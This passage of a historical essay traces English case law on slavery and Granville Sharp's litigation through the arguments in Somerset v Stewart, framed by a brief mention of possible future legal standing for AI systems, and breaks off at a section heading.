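# Test-case litigation against slavery, from Somerset's case to the Zong, and what it suggests about legal standing for AI

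## English law on slavery before 1772

Between 1765 and 1783 the English campaigner Granville Sharp and his allies fought slavery in England's courts. Their best-known success was in 1772, when the Court of King's Bench released James Somerset, an African man whom the merchant Charles Stewart (or Steuart) had bought in Virginia, brought to England and then put in chains on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1783 Sharp tried and failed to turn an insurance dispute over the slave ship Zong (Zorg in Dutch), whose crew had thrown about 130 captives overboard, into a prosecution for murder. Somerset's suit was a test case, a lawsuit that someone chooses and supports to settle a point of law for many people as well as the named party. Lawyers seeking the release of chimpanzees and elephants have since relied on Somerset's case, and it bears on whether a court could one day hear a claim on behalf of an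 AI system.

When Sharp began, nobody could say with confidence whether a person held as a slave in Virginia or Jamaica was still a slave in London. The colonies had written slave codes, Barbados from 1661, but England had none. George Van Cleve (2006), in *Somerset's Case and Its Antecedents in Imperial Perspective*, found no statute between 1540 and 1780 that dealt directly with the status of slaves brought to England.

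### Courts, precedents and writs

That left the matter to the common law, the rules English judges had built up by deciding cases. Judges were supposed to follow precedent, meaning earlier decisions on the same point, and those of King's Bench, the senior common-law court, carried the most weight. The Lord Chancellor applied a separate set of rules, called equity, in the Court of Chancery. Chancery rulings did not ordinarily bind the common-law courts, though counsel in Somerset's case cited rulings from both.

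The holding is the part of a judgment that decides the case, and it binds later courts. A dictum is a remark that the decision did not need, and it does not bind. If a judge dismisses a seller's claim for the price of a horse because it was badly drafted, and adds that nobody should sell horses on a Sunday, the remark about Sundays is dictum. The distinction is rarely that clear in real cases, and lawyers on both sides of the slavery question worked hard to argue that the passages their opponents relied on were dicta. The lack of an official transcript made this harder to settle. Lawyers in the room took notes and circulated them, and some were printed decades later.

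Habeas corpus is a court order that requires a jailer to produce a detained person and state the ground for the detention in a written answer, called the return. The judges send the prisoner back to custody if that ground is valid in law. Otherwise they free the prisoner, and they need not decide anything else about the prisoner's status.

Masters who had lost a slave to somebody else could sue in trover, a common-law claim for the value of goods wrongly taken or kept. Trover applied only to legal property, so the judges in these cases had to decide whether a human being could be goods. If they said no, the master might still have another claim, the action *per quod servitium amisit* ("whereby he lost the service"), which compensated an employer for the loss of a servant's work. A court could therefore refuse trover without freeing anyone.

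Villeinage, the hereditary unfree status of medieval English law, had almost vanished by 1600. A villein "regardant" went with a manor, while a villein "in gross" belonged to a lord personally. A villein had the rights of a free man against everyone except his lord, and a few rights against the lord too. Both sides in the slavery cases cited villeinage. Masters argued that it showed English law had long allowed one person to own another's labour for life. Their opponents replied that a lord had to prove a title older than memory, which no one could do for a family from a recent colony like Barbados, and that the law had never admitted any other kind of bondage.

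### The conflicting authorities

The oldest authority was also the weakest, because no law reporter covered the case. In about 1569 a man named Cartwright brought a slave from Russia and meant to flog him, and a court reportedly answered that "England was too pure an Air for Slaves to breathe in". The case survives as hearsay because lawyers for the pamphleteer John Lilburne cited it in the next century when they attacked the severity of his whipping. Van Cleve therefore reads it as a limit on punishment, and he notes that nobody relied on it in an English slavery case before Somerset's. Some masters thought they had no legal remedy if a slave refused to work. Miranda Kaufmann's (2008) encyclopaedia entry on slavery and the common law recounts that in 1587 Hector Nuñez complained that he had no common-law remedy against an "Ethiopian" who refused to serve him.

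The first reported dispute over slaves as property was Butts v Penny, in 1677. Thomas Butts had sold captives in Barbados for the Royal African Company, the slave-trading monopoly under royal patronage, and he sued a planter named Penny in trover. The number of captives at issue is uncertain. *Slavery in the courts*, by the historian Holly Brewer, prints two reports of the case, one with 100 captives and the other with ten and a half. The half is probably intentional. Brewer's longer study, *Creating a Common Law of Slavery* (2021), explains that the Spanish slave trade counted a child or a sick adult as a fraction of a unit. Brewer suspects that a printer mistook a handwritten ½ for a zero.

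Penny's lawyer argued that no one could have enough property in a man to support trover. King's Bench disagreed, because merchants customarily bought and sold Black people as merchandise and because the captives were infidels. According to one of the two reports, the captives counted as goods only until they became Christians, which would free them. The ruling was provisional because the Attorney General asked to be heard, and Van Cleve says that no final judgment followed, but lawyers still cited it. In 1694, in Gelly v Cleve, the Court of Common Pleas allowed trover for a Black boy on the ground that he was a heathen, without requiring proof.

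King's Bench changed direction under John Holt, who became chief justice after the revolution of 1688. The University of Maryland's *Rewriting slave law* reproduces the reports of Chamberlain v Harvey. The case concerned a man, unnamed in the reports, who was born on a Barbados plantation and whose mistress's second husband had brought him to England. He had since been baptised, left that household and gone to work for Robert Harvey at £6 a year. Willoughby Chamberlain, heir to the plantation, sued Harvey in trespass (a claim for a direct wrong) for taking a slave worth £100. The judges heard argument in 1696 and found for Harvey early the next year. They held that a master could not demand a man as a chattel, that this man was "no other than a slavish servant", and that Chamberlain should have sued for lost service. They gave no opinion on whether baptism had freed him. Holt added that trover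 was not available either, which contradicted Butts, though Chamberlain had not sued in trover.

Smith v Brown and Cooper came a few years later (the sources date it anywhere from 1701 to about 1707). A seller sued for the price of a slave, pleading that the sale had taken place in England, and Holt said that "as soon as a Negro comes into England, he becomes free", a remark Somerset's lawyers would later rely on. The editors' notes to the *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 2* also quote his advice that the seller should have pleaded a sale in Virginia, where the law allowed it. Since courts accepted that sort of fiction, a seller could get his money by changing a line of the pleading, even if the slave had been in London all along. This case too ended without a judgment. In 1772 one of the barristers against Somerset dismissed Holt's opinion as "a mere dictum", according to the printed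 report of *Somerset v. Stewart*. The objection had some merit, because the parties were arguing about a price and nobody's liberty depended on the answer.

Smith v Gould (1706) is stronger authority, because the claim was in trover and the judges did refuse it. They said that "the common law takes no notice of Negroes being different from other men," but they also suggested that the owner sue instead for the taking of "his captive," and said he could prove his title by showing that he had bought the man. Van Cleve thinks this gave owners a much stronger claim than Chamberlain had left them.

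Planters and merchants wanted a clearer statement of the law, above all about baptism. In 1729 they got one from the Attorney General, Philip Yorke, and the Solicitor General, Charles Talbot. Their opinion, only a few lines long, survives in a manuscript copy printed in Northumberland Archives' *Yorke-Talbot Opinion, 1729*. Yorke and Talbot wrote that a slave who came from the West Indies to Great Britain or Ireland did not become free, that baptism made no difference, and that the master could legally compel him to return to the plantations. They gave no reasons and cited no cases. The opinion was legal advice and bound no court. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice who heard Somerset's case, recalled that they had given it on a petition after dinner in the hall of Lincoln's Inn, one of the London societies of barristers. He doubted that anyone had taken it down with much accuracy.

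The Yorke–Talbot opinion spread nonetheless. It first appeared in print in an advertisement in the Boston Gazette in September 1730, according to *Confronting the Yorke Talbot Slavery Opinion and its legacy within English law* (Leah, 2021). London courts did not always follow it. *Baptism doth not bestow Freedom* (Glasson, 2010) cites newspaper accounts from 1735 of a Black man named Codrington Galway, whom a court at the Guildhall freed because he was a Christian in a Christian country "which allow'd of no Slavery". This was nearly the opposite of what Yorke and Talbot had advised six years earlier.

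By 1749 Yorke was Lord Chancellor, with the title Lord Hardwicke, and in Pearne v Lisle he upheld his own earlier advice. Pearne, who lived in England, was in dispute with Lisle, a visitor from Antigua, over fourteen slaves there, and had obtained a writ to stop Lisle from leaving the kingdom. Hardwicke lifted the writ. In doing so he declared that an owner could sue in trover for a slave and that Holt had been wrong, and this time he gave a reason. The colonies were subject to English law, so if English law freed a slave in London, it would have to free every slave in the colonies as well. Hardwicke took this as a reason to reject Holt's view, but an opponent of slavery could use the same argument to conclude that slaves in the colonies should be free too. Kaufmann observes that no report of the case appeared until 1790 and concludes that it had little or no force as a precedent in the meantime.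 That seems too strong, because Mansfield cited Hardwicke's ruling, with its exact date, when he gave judgment in Somerset's case.

Hardwicke's successor, Lord Northington, agreed with Holt in Shanley v Harvey (1762, though some citations have 1763). A slave had worked for an employer with his former master's permission, and the master claimed the money that the employer left him. Northington found for the slave and awarded him costs. He also said that a man became free as soon as he set foot on English ground, that a Black servant could sue a master for ill usage, and that he could have habeas corpus if confined. Kaufmann classes all of these statements as dictum, whereas Van Cleve describes them as Northington's holding. The statement about freedom could be either, since a free man had an obvious right to keep a legacy, but those about ill usage and habeas corpus went well beyond a dispute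 over money.

By the mid-1760s the English authorities on slavery conflicted. Under Butts and Gelly, and in Hardwicke's view, a master could recover the value of a slave taken from him in London, as he could for goods. Holt's court had rejected that claim but suggested another form of action. Holt and Northington had said the slave was free, while the Crown's two chief lawyers had said he was not. In 1746 Viner's Abridgement, a digest of English law, gave Butts as the rule and Holt's view as the dissent. As late as 1771 Mansfield remarked that the question of property in slaves in England had "never been solemnly determined".

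### Near slavery

Van Cleve thinks the confusion comes partly from asking whether slavery was "legal" in England. He asks instead which country's law determined a person's status on arrival, and how much power the master kept. He argues that most of the authorities agreed that English law governed, and that it took away a colonial owner's near-total power without ending the enslaved person's duty to serve. He calls the result "near slavery".

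His scale runs from chattel slavery to freedom from every legal disability of servile birth or purchase. In chattel slavery, an owner may sell a person, leave him in a will, and maim or kill him with almost no legal consequence, and the person's children inherit the status. A master in England could buy and sell a near slave, lock him up, ship him abroad and work him for life without wages. On this account, the master could not use unlimited violence, and it is unclear whether children inherited the condition. Physical evidence of ownership is plentiful. A London Gazette advertisement of 1685 sought the return of a Black boy in a silver collar engraved with his owner's coat of arms, and sales of slaves in England continued into the 1760s and beyond.

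Two minor court records fit the theory well. In 1690 Katherine Auker, whose master had imprisoned her, complained of torture, and in 1717 John Ceaser complained that he had gone fourteen years without wages. The Middlesex magistrates treated each as a kind of apprentice and ordered limited relief, but would not release either from service. Their status seems to have fallen between that of a chattel slave, who could not have brought the complaint, and that of a free servant, who would hardly have needed permission to leave.

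Near slavery, however, is Van Cleve's own label for a pattern he reconstructed, and to make the pattern hold he has to treat Yorke and Talbot's opinion, Pearne and Shanley as exceptions, though they are the most prominent authorities of the forty years before Somerset's case. The limit on violence was also weak in practice. Nobody prosecuted David Lisle for beating Jonathan Strong nearly to death, and Strong's injuries first drew Sharp into the subject in 1765. Brewer rejects Van Cleve's reconstruction. She argues that real slavery existed in England, that Charles II's judges created it by allowing people to be absolute property, and that Holt's court tried to undo their work. If she is right, the Somerset judgment attacked an established law of slavery, whereas Van Cleve's account makes Mansfield's refusal to recognise chattel slavery in England fairly predictable. Near slavery is probably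 a better description of how masters and magistrates behaved than of any rule a lawyer could have relied on in King's Bench.

Nobody knows how many people lived in this condition. The usual figure of 14,000 to 15,000 comes from the courtroom in 1772, where John Dunning, arguing against Somerset's release, put the number of slaves in England at about 14,000. He called this "the most exact intelligence I am able to procure", but he also wanted the judges to worry about freeing them all at once. Serjeant Davy, for Somerset, repeated the number but qualified it with "if so". Earlier in the hearing, when the great number of slaves in English ports came up, someone in court had objected that a whole fleet would usually carry fewer than six. Historians' estimates of the number of Black people in England by 1772, as Van Cleve reports them, run from 3,000 to 15,000. Only some of those people were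 slaves, so Dunning's figure looks high. Mansfield still used it to estimate that freeing them, at £50 a head, would cost their owners more than £700,000.

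## What a test case is, and Granville Sharp's suits of 1765 to 1771

The backers of a test case choose a suit, or take one up and pay for it, because they want the ruling to affect people beyond the parties. Most of the people whose lawsuits made the law on slavery had no such aim. Thomas Butts wanted the value of his captives, and the master in Shanley v Harvey wanted a legacy. If Penny had paid, Butts would presumably have been satisfied, and later lawyers would have had no ruling in his suit to cite. Rulings in ordinary suits like these can affect thousands of people, but only as a side effect.

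A prosecution, unlike a test case, aims to punish an offender in the Crown's name. But in eighteenth-century England a prosecution could also serve as a test case, because private people could start prosecutions and pay for them. One of Sharp's cases was a private prosecution of this kind.

A test case needs a claimant whom a judge or jury would like to help. It also needs facts that leave only the disputed point of law to decide, since a court that can settle the matter on an easier ground usually will. The court's rulings should bind other courts, and the claimant should seek a remedy that the court cannot grant or refuse without deciding the point. A defendant who expects to lose can avoid a ruling by giving the claimant what he wants. The claimant is usually right to accept, but the case then sets no precedent for the next person, so the backers have to be willing to turn down a good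 offer.

A test case is more likely to reach a ruling if the opponent wants one too. A master with one slave in London could let him go without much loss, but the planters as a group had a reason to find out what the law was. In Somerset's case, according to English Heritage's *The Somerset v Stewart Case*, both sides refused to settle and West Indian planters paid Stewart's lawyers. Sharp's earlier cases never combined all the conditions for a good test case.

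### Jonathan Strong

Sharp came to the subject by accident. He was a clerk in the Ordnance Office, and his brother William, a surgeon, treated the poor for free every morning. Prince Hoare's *Memoirs of Granville Sharp, Esq* (1820), compiled from Sharp's own papers, describes how Sharp met Jonathan Strong at the surgery door in 1765. Strong was lame and nearly blind. David Lisle, a lawyer from Barbados, had beaten him about the head with a pistol and then turned him out into the street as useless. William got him into St Bartholomew's Hospital for four and a half months, and the brothers later found him a job with an apothecary named Brown.

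Two years later Lisle saw Strong, healthy again, riding behind a hackney coach. Lisle sold him for £30 to James Kerr, a Jamaica planter, who would not pay until Strong was on board ship. Lisle lured Strong to a public house, where two of the Lord Mayor's officers seized him and put him in the Poultry Compter, a City jail. The keepers told Sharp's messenger that they had no such prisoner. Sharp went himself, insisted on seeing Strong, and got the Lord Mayor to hold a hearing on 18 September 1767.

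The Lord Mayor said that Strong had stolen nothing and was free to go. The captain of the Jamaica ship grabbed Strong by the arm anyway. The city coroner, standing behind Sharp, whispered, "Charge him." Sharp told the captain that he charged him with assault, and the captain let go.

This freed Strong without settling any point of law. The Lord Mayor was acting as a magistrate, whose decisions bound no other court, and he had found only that Strong had committed no offence. He did not have to decide whether Kerr owned Strong.

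A better chance came a few days later, when Kerr sued Sharp and another brother, James, for depriving him of his property. (Hoare names Lisle as the plaintiff, but Sharp named Kerr in a 1793 letter, which J. T. Rutt sent to the *Monthly Repository* in 1807.) If Strong was property, the brothers owed damages, so a court would have found it hard to avoid deciding whether he was. But Sharp's solicitor showed him the Yorke–Talbot opinion, told him that Lord Mansfield agreed with it, and said that they could not defend him.

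### The tract of 1769

Sharp had never opened a law book except the Bible, which he counted as one. But as an apprentice he had taught himself Greek, because a man in the house kept telling him that he misread the New Testament, and Hebrew for much the same reason. He now spent nearly two years searching the indexes of a law library that his bookseller had just bought and copying extracts into a folio notebook. William Blackstone, the best-known writer on English law, gave him little encouragement.

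Sharp published the result in 1769 as *A Representation of the Injustice and Dangerous Tendency of Tolerating Slavery*. He set Holt's authority against that of Yorke and Talbot. He also argued that their opinion applied only to a slave who had given up his freedom in a written contract, a condition they had failed to state. To the claim that a person could be owned like a horse or a dog, he replied that a claimant would first have to prove the slave "neither man, woman nor child" (quoted in Watner, *In Favorem Libertatis*, 1980).

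Sharp based his main argument on two statutes. An act of Henry VIII bound every foreigner in England to obey English law. Sharp reasoned that anyone bound by that law was the king's subject while in the country, and had the king's protection. Under the Habeas Corpus Act of 1679, no subject living in England could be sent overseas as a prisoner, and the Act made no exception for colour or rank. The victim could recover at least £500 in damages, plus treble costs, from each person responsible, including anyone who had drawn up the papers or given advice.

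Sharp listed six people liable in Strong's case: Kerr, Lisle, the two officers, the notary who handled the bill of sale, and the captain. Their combined liability was at least £3,000, over a man sold for £30. Sharp warned that even acting as counsel or attorney for such a claim was dangerous. The rest of the tract dealt with the harm that slavery would do in England, with notes on the cruelty of the colonial codes. It also discussed villeinage, which Sharp thought far too obsolete to support a new kind of bondage.

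Hoare calls these arguments irresistible, but according to Watner, lawyers at the time were convinced that the 1679 Act was not meant to cover Black people. The argument about the Act was also narrower than the tract's title suggests. A judge could have accepted it in full and still ruled only that a master could not ship a servant abroad, without deciding what work the master could demand in London.

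Before printing the tract, Sharp circulated at least twenty manuscript copies among lawyers. Kerr's attorneys delayed the suit for eight court terms, though the rules allowed only three. Sharp refused a compromise, and the court eventually dismissed the suit because Kerr had not pursued it, and ordered him to pay treble costs. Sharp believed that the tract had intimidated Kerr's lawyers. If so, it also deprived him of a case in which the court would have had to rule on his argument.

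### Mary Hylas

While that suit dragged on, John Hylas came to Sharp about his wife. John and Mary Hylas had been born into slavery in Barbados, and their separate owners had brought them to England in 1754. They married in 1758 with the consent of both owners, and John lived as a free man afterwards. In 1766 the Newtons, who had owned Mary, sent her back to the West Indies to be sold.

John sued Newton for damages in the Court of Common Pleas, where Chief Justice Wilmot tried the case on 3 December 1768. Sharp attended and wrote a report, which Hoare prints. Sir Fletcher Norton, for Newton, came in while the clerk was still swearing in the jury. He told the judge that the great question of keeping slaves in England was now likely to come before him, and that a judicial answer was very desirable. Norton said London had more than 20,000 Black people, and Sharp noted that there would soon be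 20,000 more if Norton won.

Sharp finally had an opponent who wanted a ruling, but Newton did not get one because John had an easier claim. The court asked John to choose between his wife's return and damages, and he chose his wife. It ordered Newton to bring her back by the first ship, or within six months at the latest. Watner gives the damages as one shilling. Sharp was indignant that John had to choose, and thought him entitled to both his wife and at least £500.

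Watner concludes that Mary Hylas won her freedom as the wife of a freed man, and that the decision did nothing for anyone else. Sharp also relied heavily on the marriage in his notes, where he wrote that husband and wife were one person in law, so if the husband was free the wife must be free as well. This was a good argument for Mary, but it could not help an unmarried man held on a ship. The marriage made the case moving, and it also let the court decide it without ruling on slavery in general. Mary was overseas and was not a party to the suit.

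### Thomas Lewis

On the night of 2 July 1770, Robert Stapylton, who claimed to own Thomas Lewis, seized him in Chelsea with the help of two hired watermen. They dragged Lewis on his back into the Thames and then into a boat, tied his legs, tried to gag him with a stick, and rowed him to a ship bound for Jamaica. Servants of Mrs Banks, a neighbour and the mother of the naturalist Joseph Banks, heard him shouting and ran out, but they fell back when the men claimed to have a warrant from the Lord Mayor.

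Mrs Banks went to Sharp the next morning. The captain ignored a magistrate's warrant at Gravesend and sailed. Contrary winds then held the ship in the Downs, an anchorage off Kent, long enough for Mrs Banks's servant to arrive with a writ of habeas corpus. By 7 July Lewis was back in London.

The writ had freed him without any judge having to consider whether Stapylton had a right to hold him, so that question had to come up in a prosecution. A grand jury indicted Stapylton and the watermen for assault and imprisonment "with intent to transport and sell him as a slave". The quoted words are from the title of a manuscript that the archive catalogue SNAC lists as *The proceedings in the cause of the King*.

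Sharp then tried to settle. He offered to drop the case if Stapylton would publicly acknowledge his fault, give security for his good behaviour and pay the costs. He had drafted similar terms in 1767 for the six men in Strong's case. A published apology might deter other masters and was much cheaper than a trial, but it would not have bound any court. Stapylton refused and moved the case to King's Bench, which brought it before Mansfield. Hoare thinks he did this mainly to run up the prosecution's costs. Sharp wrote to Mrs Banks, who was paying, that he regretted agreeing to an indictment.

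At the trial, on 20 February 1771, Stapylton argued in his defence that Lewis belonged to him. Mansfield asked Stapylton's counsel whether they could trace a title. They could show that Lewis had been Stapylton's servant, and they said that Stapylton had bought him in 1762. Mansfield answered that Lewis's colour proved nothing about ownership. He told the jurors that if they thought Lewis was Stapylton's property, they should return a special verdict, finding the facts and leaving the law to the judges. Otherwise they should convict. Van Cleve thinks Mansfield had in mind a full argument before the Twelve Judges, the combined bench of the three main common-law courts.

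John Dunning, who would appear against Somerset a year later, represented Lewis. He held up Sharp's tract and said he would maintain in any court in the kingdom that no such property could exist. But he also told the jury that Stapylton had failed to prove his title, so there was no need to discuss the law. The jurors called out "No property, no property", and then "Guilty".

Under Mansfield's direction, the judges would reach the general question only if Lewis lost on the facts. Dunning had a client to protect, and Lewis was far better off with an opponent who could not prove ownership. Someone seeking a precedent would have wanted a master who could. Because Lewis won on the facts, the verdict did not help anyone whose master could produce a valid bill of sale.

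### Why Mansfield wanted the point left open

After the verdict Mansfield told Dunning that "perhaps it is much better it should never be finally discussed or settled". He did not know what would follow if masters lost their property by accidentally bringing slaves to England. He also wanted masters to think their slaves were free, and slaves to think they were not, because he thought both would then behave better.

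Mansfield probably had a further reason to avoid the question, though he did not say so. He said during the trial that he had granted several writs of habeas corpus to masters who wanted their slaves back. If he ruled that nobody could own a slave in England, he would be admitting that those orders were wrong, but if he ruled for Stapylton, King's Bench would be siding with a man who had tried to have his servant gagged and shipped to Jamaica.

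Mansfield continued this approach after the trial. When the prosecution asked for sentence in June, he expressed doubts about the evidence and advised Mrs Banks not to bring Stapylton up for sentencing, since she had Lewis with her. Van Cleve notes that Mansfield questioned whether Lewis should have testified, and that it is uncertain whether this concern was genuine. Stapylton went unpunished. Sharp wrote a protest calling this an open contempt of the laws of England, but did not share it at first.

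At the Lewis trial, Mansfield heard Stapylton's evidence of title and told his counsel that proof of the purchase would acquit the defendants. Van Cleve points out that Mansfield could have ruled this evidence inadmissible if he had believed arrival in England freed a slave. The trial is hard to square with Legal History Blog's *Lyall's "Granville Sharp's Cases on Slavery"* (2017), a notice of Andrew Lyall's edition of Sharp's case papers, which includes the statement that by about the 1760s English law plainly did not allow one person to own another.

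### What the claimants did for themselves

*Granville Sharp (1735-1813)*, on Brycchan Carey's website, says Sharp made it his practice to find out about kidnappings and take them to court. In these three cases, though, the victims or their allies came to him. When the officers seized Strong at the public house, he sent for his employer, Brown, but Lisle frightened Brown off. Strong then wrote from the jail to Sharp, who did not at first recognise his name. Hylas brought his own complaint two years after his wife was shipped off. Sharp suggested that a man in Hylas's position might have kept quiet for fear that his old master would ship him off too.

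Lewis made enough noise on the riverbank for the neighbours to hear. At the trial he gave a long account of his life, and Van Cleve says Mansfield let the jury see that he believed Lewis. While the case was pending, Lewis lodged for a time with John Thomas, another Black man in London, until Thomas took a post as a servant on a voyage to the East Indies. Sharp provided Lewis with a schoolmaster, and Mrs Banks complained that Lewis skipped the lessons. By then the case was partly hers and Sharp's, and Sharp worried that "the poor ignorant lad's indiscretion" might frustrate her generous plan of establishing his liberty.

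### Was Somerset's the first test case?

*What is Your Verdict?* (Aron, 2020) quotes the American animal-rights lawyer Steven Wise, who wrote a book about Somerset's trial, calling the case "the first example of what we would call a legal test case". Wise's reasons are that seven barristers appeared at a time when few cases had even one, and that the slaveholding interests were terrified. Those are signs of an important and expensive case, but not necessarily of a test case. Before Somerset's case, Norton had already asked for a ruling on slavery in 1768, and Dunning had been ready to argue the point in 1771.

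*Wilkes v Wood* (1763) is also an earlier candidate, though outside slavery. According to the English Reports, counsel told the court that the case chiefly concerned "the general question" of whether a Secretary of State could have a house broken open and papers seized under a warrant that named nobody. John Wilkes had a grievance of his own, but so did Somerset, so a definition strict enough to exclude Wilkes's case as an ordinary suit with wide effects would also put Somerset's in doubt. Wise's claim is safer if it is confined to slavery. Somerset's was the first English slavery case in which both sides had the money and the will to go on to judgment and nobody disputed that the master had bought the man.

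## Habeas corpus and positive law in Somerset v Stewart

James Somerset was born in West Africa around 1741. Slave traders bought him when he was about eight and sold him in Virginia in 1749 to Charles Stewart, a Scottish merchant who dealt in slaves at Norfolk and later became a senior customs official. Stewart took Somerset to Boston in 1764 and then to London, in 1768 according to the historian Dana Rabin and in 1769 according to Van Cleve. On 1 October 1771 Somerset left Stewart's house and refused to go back. Slave hunters seized him on 26 November and, on Stewart's orders, handed him to John Knowles, captain of the Ann and Mary, then in the Thames. Knowles put him in irons. The ship was bound for Jamaica, where Stewart wanted him sold to a plantation.

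Somerset could not get to a court from the ship, so his godparents, Thomas Walkin, Elizabeth Cade and John Marlow, applied to Lord Mansfield for a writ of habeas corpus. They had sponsored his baptism in London that February. Lincoln's Inn credits Sharp with prompting them to apply. The godparents acted much like a next friend, someone who sues on behalf of a party unable to sue alone.

Sources disagree about the date of the writ. *The Sommersett Case*, in Howell's State Trials, dates the godparents' affidavits to 3 December and reports that Mansfield granted the writ on the basis of them. English Heritage gives the same date for the godparents' application. Van Cleve dates the writ to 28 November, citing the original, which survives in the court's records with the return. Gourlay (2010), in *Anatomy of the Somerset Case of 1772*, supports the earlier date, placing the writ two days after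 the capture. The date is probably 28 November, because the original writ is better evidence than a later printed collection. The affidavits may have been sworn afterwards to complete the file, but that is a guess. Van Cleve adds that on the morning of the writ an irritated Mansfield had refused a renewed request for judgment against Stapylton, who had kidnapped Thomas Lewis.

On 9 December Knowles brought Somerset before Mansfield, who referred the matter to the full Court of King's Bench. Somerset and his sureties gave a bond that he would appear there the following term. Mansfield gave the other side until then to settle the wording of the return.

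### The return

A writ of habeas corpus goes to whoever is holding the prisoner, so the formal defendant was Knowles, the ship's captain, and Stewart's lawyers spoke as if they were there to defend him. Knowles stated in the return that there were slaves in Africa, that the colonies needed the trade in them, and that under the laws of Virginia and Jamaica they were goods and chattels. He said that Somerset was one of these slaves, and that Stewart had bought him, never freed him, and brought him to England on business, intending to take him back. Somerset had then left without Stewart's consent, and Stewart had put him on board the ship to be carried to Jamaica and sold.

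Courts then generally had to accept the facts in a return as true. This made the case much simpler than Lewis's, in which the jury had convicted Stapylton because he could not prove he had bought Lewis. Somerset's case involved no jury and no title to trace, and the judges had only to decide whether the facts Knowles gave legally justified keeping Somerset on the ship.

The return also limited Stewart to a single ground, that Somerset was his property. Stewart admitted that he was holding Somerset for sale abroad. He did not claim that Somerset had ever agreed to work for him, and that omission would cause his lawyers trouble in May.

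### The case for Somerset

Van Cleve counts five days of argument, while Gourlay counts eight hearings over five months. Somerset's lawyers worked without pay. William Davy and John Glynn, both serjeants (senior barristers), opened in February. James Mansfield (no relation of the judge), Francis Hargrave and John Alleyne followed in May.

Davy had to address villeinage, the nearest thing to slavery that English law had ever accepted. He called it a usurpation of natural rights that had died out for good reasons, and said that even if it survived in theory, it could not cover Somerset. He also argued at length that the Court of Common Pleas, a rival of King's Bench that could hear slavery cases too, would never accept villeinage as a basis for slavery. This came close to a threat, since it meant that a ruling for Stewart would set the two courts against each other.

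Davy also asked what applying Virginia law in London would mean. In Virginia, he said, Stewart could beat Somerset to death with impunity, or cut off part of his foot for trying to escape. Both would be crimes in England. England also would not let a Turk bring over his Circassian slaves and rape them. Since an English court would have to reject these powers, Davy argued, it had to disregard the foreign status that conferred them. That last step is questionable, because a court could forbid the violence and still enforce the duty to work, which is roughly what Van Cleve thinks English courts had been doing for a century.

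Somerset was baptised, and some older authorities suggested that baptism freed a slave, but Davy said he would not rely on that argument. He lost little by giving it up, since the Yorke–Talbot opinion had rejected the idea in 1729, and a ruling on baptism would not have helped anyone still unbaptised.

Glynn told the judges he was certain the convenience of the slave colonies would not influence them. He argued that the law disliked villeinage so much that any other form of bondage would need a statute. Henry Marchant, an American lawyer who heard the arguments, was unimpressed. He wrote in his diary that the difference between British and American soil was a "plausible Pretence" to "cheat an honest American of his slave". He saw no difference in principle between using slaves in a business and profiting from the slave trade, as England did. He also thought the arguments would apply just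 as well in the colonies, which was what worried the planters.

Hargrave, a junior barrister who had volunteered for the case, made his reputation with his speech of 14 May. According to Capel Lofft's report, *Somerset v. Stewart*, he began by arguing that the judges had to decide only whether slavery was lawful in England, not whether it was lawful in the colonies. Hargrave thought the history of villeinage settled that question. English law had allowed one kind of bondage and had set strict rules for proving it. If another kind had ever existed, the law books would contain remedies and procedures for it, and the lack of any was strong evidence against Stewart.

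Hargrave then addressed the possibility that Somerset had agreed to serve. He argued that English law would probably not let a man bind himself by contract to serve for life, and would certainly not let him give another man despotic power over himself. If the law refused to enforce slavery that a man had consented to, it could hardly enforce slavery imposed on him by force. Even a master with a valid contract should have gone to court instead of seizing the man himself. Hargrave also cited a French case of 1759 in which a slave, jailed in Paris at his master's request, sued from prison and won his freedom. Either Mansfield or Stewart's counsel objected that the slave had won only because his master had failed to register him at the port. Lofft's notes do not separate the two speakers.

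Alleyne's speech was shorter but may have mattered more to the result. He argued that some relations between people are natural and hold everywhere, but that slavery is a "municipal" relation, created by the law of a particular place, and lapses when the parties move to a country without that law. The judges said they approved of the distinction and gave marriage as an example. A properly solemnised marriage was valid everywhere, but a parent's power over the children varied between countries.

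### The case for Stewart

James Wallace defended slavery outright. He said that most of the world practised it and that nobody had shown him an English law against it. He argued that villeins had been slaves in all but name, and that there were still some under Elizabeth I. Parliament had made West Indian property liable for its owners' debts and had transferred the African Company's slaves to another company, so he concluded that it regarded slaves as property. He added that if a change of place could free a slave, a slave who walked out of Virginia into a neighbouring territory without slavery would also be free. Wallace even cited the Habeas Corpus Act, on which Sharp had built his tract of 1769, saying that it acknowledged a right to seize people by force for service abroad. Hargrave had already complained that Stewart was taking advantage of one badly worded clause in the Act.

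When the hearing resumed a week later, John Dunning argued for Stewart. A year earlier, as Lewis's lawyer, he had denied that anyone could own a man in England. Now he told the judges that he did not wish to defend slavery and feared that most of the audience was against him. He did not claim that Stewart could kill or eat Somerset, and he accepted that the master of the Russian slave in Cartwright's case had lost his Russian powers of punishment on arrival. Dunning said that Stewart needed only Somerset's service.

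Dunning argued that every country has masters and servants, and that countries differ only in how they create the relation, as they do in their forms of marriage. A husband and wife remain married when they cross a border, so he thought a master and servant should keep their relation too. He said the servant's consent was not essential, because English magistrates could compel idle people to work and parishes bound poor children as apprentices without asking them. He concluded that the court should treat Somerset as the kind of English servant he most resembled and hold him to service for life. Since a master could fetch back an ordinary servant on his own authority, Dunning thought the only real dispute was whether Stewart should have applied to a court first.

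This clever argument gave Mansfield a much narrower way to rule for Stewart than Wallace's had. Van Cleve concludes from it that the planters who were paying for the defence did not much mind losing Somerset, provided that the judges avoided a broad ruling. He points out that Dunning spent a good deal of time on Jamaica, with its 166,914 slaves worth £50 each (about £8.3 million in all) and its danger of insurrection. None of that bore on whether Stewart could detain one man in London. But Van Cleve also quotes the General Evening Post of 28 May, which reported that the planters had made Stewart promise not to settle, because nobody sensible would invest in slaves if English law did not confirm the colonial law of property in them. If the report was accurate, the planters wanted the court to confirm that law and would not have been content with a defeat, even one that did them no harm.

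Dunning's argument did not match the return. He was defending a master's right to a servant's labour, but Knowles had stated that Stewart meant to sell Somerset in Jamaica, after which Stewart would have had no labour from him. Notes by William Ashhurst, one of the judges, record Mansfield saying that the return renounced the idea of a contract of service.

Davy, replying for Somerset, was willing to admit some relation of master and servant while Somerset lived under Stewart's roof. But he denied that a court could treat a man as a servant in England and then let his master remove him to a country where he would be a slave again, since that would only suspend slavery for as long as the master pleased. He said that English statutes provided for each group that had to work without consent, such as apprentices, and that the same arrangements made in France would not bind anyone in England.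 Less humanely, he took up Dunning's figure of 14,000 slaves in England and warned of "a nation of enemies in the heart of a State".

### Mansfield looks for a way out

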